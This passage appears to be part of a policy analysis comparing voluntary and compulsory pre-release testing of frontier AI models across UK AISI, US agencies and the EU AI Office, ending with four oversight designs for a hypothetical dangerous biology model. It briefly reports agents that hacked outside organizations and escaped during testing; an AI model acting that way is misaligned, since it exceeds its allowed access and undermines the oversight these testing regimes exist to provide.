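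*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before they were released. Testers in several other countries, including the United States, use the institute's free evaluation software, Inspect. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. A government can provide all of these without forcing companies to do anything.

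UK AISI still sees only what developers choose to show it. Its researchers don't learn how companies train the leading models, and the institute shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). So Britain's voluntary system isn't especially open either, although UK AISI publishes more about American models than CAISI does.

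In September 2026 the institute lost access for a time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

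The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. By the second report, Mythos 5.1 had been with its partners for almost six weeks.

The official also said the US had followed this policy with "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested before its public release, at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. US agencies may have finished testing Astra first, or the US may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

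A British law might not have helped, because it would have left the developers with conflicting demands from two governments, and they might have kept their models out of Britain. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a related argument in early December, when he rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

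In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it wants new legal powers. It lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of legal powers to access models and halt their deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It also wants to protect the cooperation that UK AISI already has, so it sees a law as adding to that cooperation rather than replacing it.

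Reynolds's objection matters much less for the United States, because many leading developers are American and would find it very hard to abandon their home market to avoid a test.

### The EU's powers and how it has used them

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Christoph describes them as a series of steps:

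1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and require access that can include source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Before using its stronger powers, the office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $100 billion in annual sales could face a fine of up to $3 billion.

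The EU AI Office has moved slowly so far. It told companies that it would rather begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). By mid-October it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that hacked outside organizations that summer. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews).

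The Commission told Bloomberg in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though press accounts often call this an investigation. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In these two cases, then, the office had not yet inspected a model, restricted one or fined anyone.

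Four months is too little time to call the powers a failure. The Commission took a similar approach to its law on online platforms, opening cases against X and others early on but issuing no fines in those cases during the first year. But the AI Office has fewer people for enforcement. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and warns that few outside experts can evaluate frontier models.

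The AI Act may also be too narrow, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly. A US law could avoid this dispute by expressly covering models that developers use only internally.

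The EU's experience is better evidence about requiring developers to answer questions than about testing before release, because the AI Act doesn't require the office's approval before a model is released. It does show the value of a set procedure, since OpenAI and Anthropic received questions and could reply before facing any penalty. The June export order gave Anthropic no comparable chance to answer formal questions first, although acting that quickly would have been valuable in a real emergency.

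### The argument over compulsion

The White House, its adviser David Sacks and the British government all favor voluntary testing. Their best argument is that testers need a developer's trust, because they need its help as well as its model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower without the Chinese developer's prompt. If a reluctant company handed over its weights with poor instructions, the testers might conclude that the model was safer than it is.

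Voluntary relationships have led to unusually close cooperation. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked on their safeguards with both UK AISI and CAISI in 2025, and how developers gave the testers deep access to their systems. Officials can also share secrets more easily with a few companies they trust than with every developer a law might cover. An NSA employee might tell a cleared engineer at one company about a foreign hacking method, but would hesitate to put it in a standard notice to 20 companies.

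Supporters of voluntary testing also fear that required testing would create a queue for licenses. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. At that pace, one team could finish about 16 models a year. If developers submitted 25, the team would end the year about six months behind, and a developer might lose its lead over foreign rivals while it waited. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline after which a model could be released, but an agency that kept missing the deadline would be letting models through unexamined.

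The main objection to voluntary testing is that a company can refuse when testing matters most. No leading American developer is publicly known to have refused a request to test an unreleased model. That is encouraging, but refusals could easily stay secret, and companies that cooperate today may stop when they are short of money or a rival is about to launch. Voluntary testing also depends on the government behaving predictably, and the June export order gave developers reason to doubt that it would.

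Senators Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner want the law to require developers to submit models for testing, as does the coalition of consumer and family groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September. At present, a careful developer that volunteers a model for testing risks a delay that a less careful rival can avoid. Requiring every large developer to submit its models would remove that advantage.

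A law could also let companies challenge a finding. Christopher Koopman's complaint in Breaking Defense about the NSA's secret benchmark would still apply if Congress only made the same test compulsory. An appeal would therefore need a judge or panel with security clearances, and the company would need at least a summary of the finding to respond to.

Another advantage of testing required by law is public accountability, because agencies that write binding rules usually have to publish a draft and consider comments. Ropes & Gray notes that the NSA's criteria are not subject to this process. Congress could easily lose this advantage by keeping the criteria classified, since outsiders would then know little more than they do now, apart from any reports that Congress required.

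Congress could increase CAISI's budget and leave its agreements voluntary, so the need for funding is not a strong argument for requiring tests by law. UK AISI did warn in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But Britain pays for good testing without a law that compels companies, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a compulsory program without providing any money.

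A licensing system that required approval for every small update would probably slow American companies in their competition with China, as the Trump administration fears. A short test of only the most capable models is easier to defend. The 21 days in Warner's bill aren't much longer than the delays officials caused for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 without a testing law.

### A dangerous biology model under four designs

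Suppose a developer is 25 days from launching a closed model that is no better at hacking than models already on sale. But biologists find that it can guide a person with basic training through the hardest steps of making a known weapon, and that its filters miss many of the relevant questions.

Under EO 14409, the NSA probably wouldn't review the model, and CAISI couldn't stop the launch even if it found the danger. The table shows how four other designs would handle the same model.

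| Design | Who tests the biology | Who decides about the launch | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lead agency | Its own staff or borrowed experts | The head of the agency | Needs an act of Congress |
| Several specialists with a named decider | Energy Department laboratories and CAISI | One official chosen in advance | Needs an act of Congress |
| Certified private auditors | An auditor with biological expertise | The developer, unless the supervising agency can step in | Needs an act of Congress |
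| Licensing regulator | Its own staff or contractors | The regulator | Built into the license |

**One lead agency** would give the developer a single office to deal with and make clear who was responsible for a mistake. But it might test best for the risks it already understands. The NSA, for example, could find nothing alarming in a model's hacking results and have few people able to judge its answers on biology. The Energy Department would be more likely to catch a model with dangerous biology answers, but it could do worse than the NSA with one that was dangerous only for hacking. A lead agency would need a duty to bring in outside specialists for every major risk, instead of consulting them "as appropriate".

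**Several specialists with a named decider** would fit the way knowledge is already spread across the government. The decider would need a rule for combining the specialists' findings, and that rule should be to respond to the worst one. For example, the NSA might rate a model's hacking risk at 1 out of 5, while the Energy Department and CAISI rate its biology risk at 5. The average would be 3, which sounds moderate even though the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

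A president could set up most of this design by order, since the agencies already employ the testers. The Commerce Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence, for example, could decide on release. Any such official would face pressure to protect American companies. If the official had to give written reasons for overruling a serious finding, Congress could later check whether the reasons were scientific or political. Without a new law, though, the official could only ask the developer to wait.

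**Certified private auditors** could probably handle this case better than a nuclear one, because much of the relevant biology is public. Their number could also grow with demand. But developers would probably choose and pay them. Because experts can disagree sharply, as the chemists who judged Mythos 5.1 did, a developer could look for an auditor whose honest view was lenient. The government could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers.

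It would also have to decide what happens after a bad audit. The Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision on hacking assessments to government agencies, and the same rule could apply here. Under that rule, the auditor would send the biological finding to both the supervising agency and the company's board, and the agency would decide whether the model could launch.

**A licensing regulator** could stop this model most reliably, because the developer couldn't launch it until the regulator agreed. The regulator could also allow a limited release, such as licensing a version for vetted research laboratories at once and holding back public access until the filters worked. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports that a British research group has asked for a regulator with similar powers to compel access and set conditions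 for release.

This design is also the most expensive and the slowest to build. The regulator would have to hire specialists whom CAISI and the national laboratories already struggle to spare, and harmless models would wait alongside dangerous ones. Congress could require licenses only for the most capable models and have them granted automatically if the regulator missed a 30-day deadline. But a panel of biologists might need 40 days to settle a dispute over this model, which would then be approved before they finished. The deadline should stop running once a tester reports a serious danger, and the developer should be able to appeal quickly if it thinks the tester is wrong.
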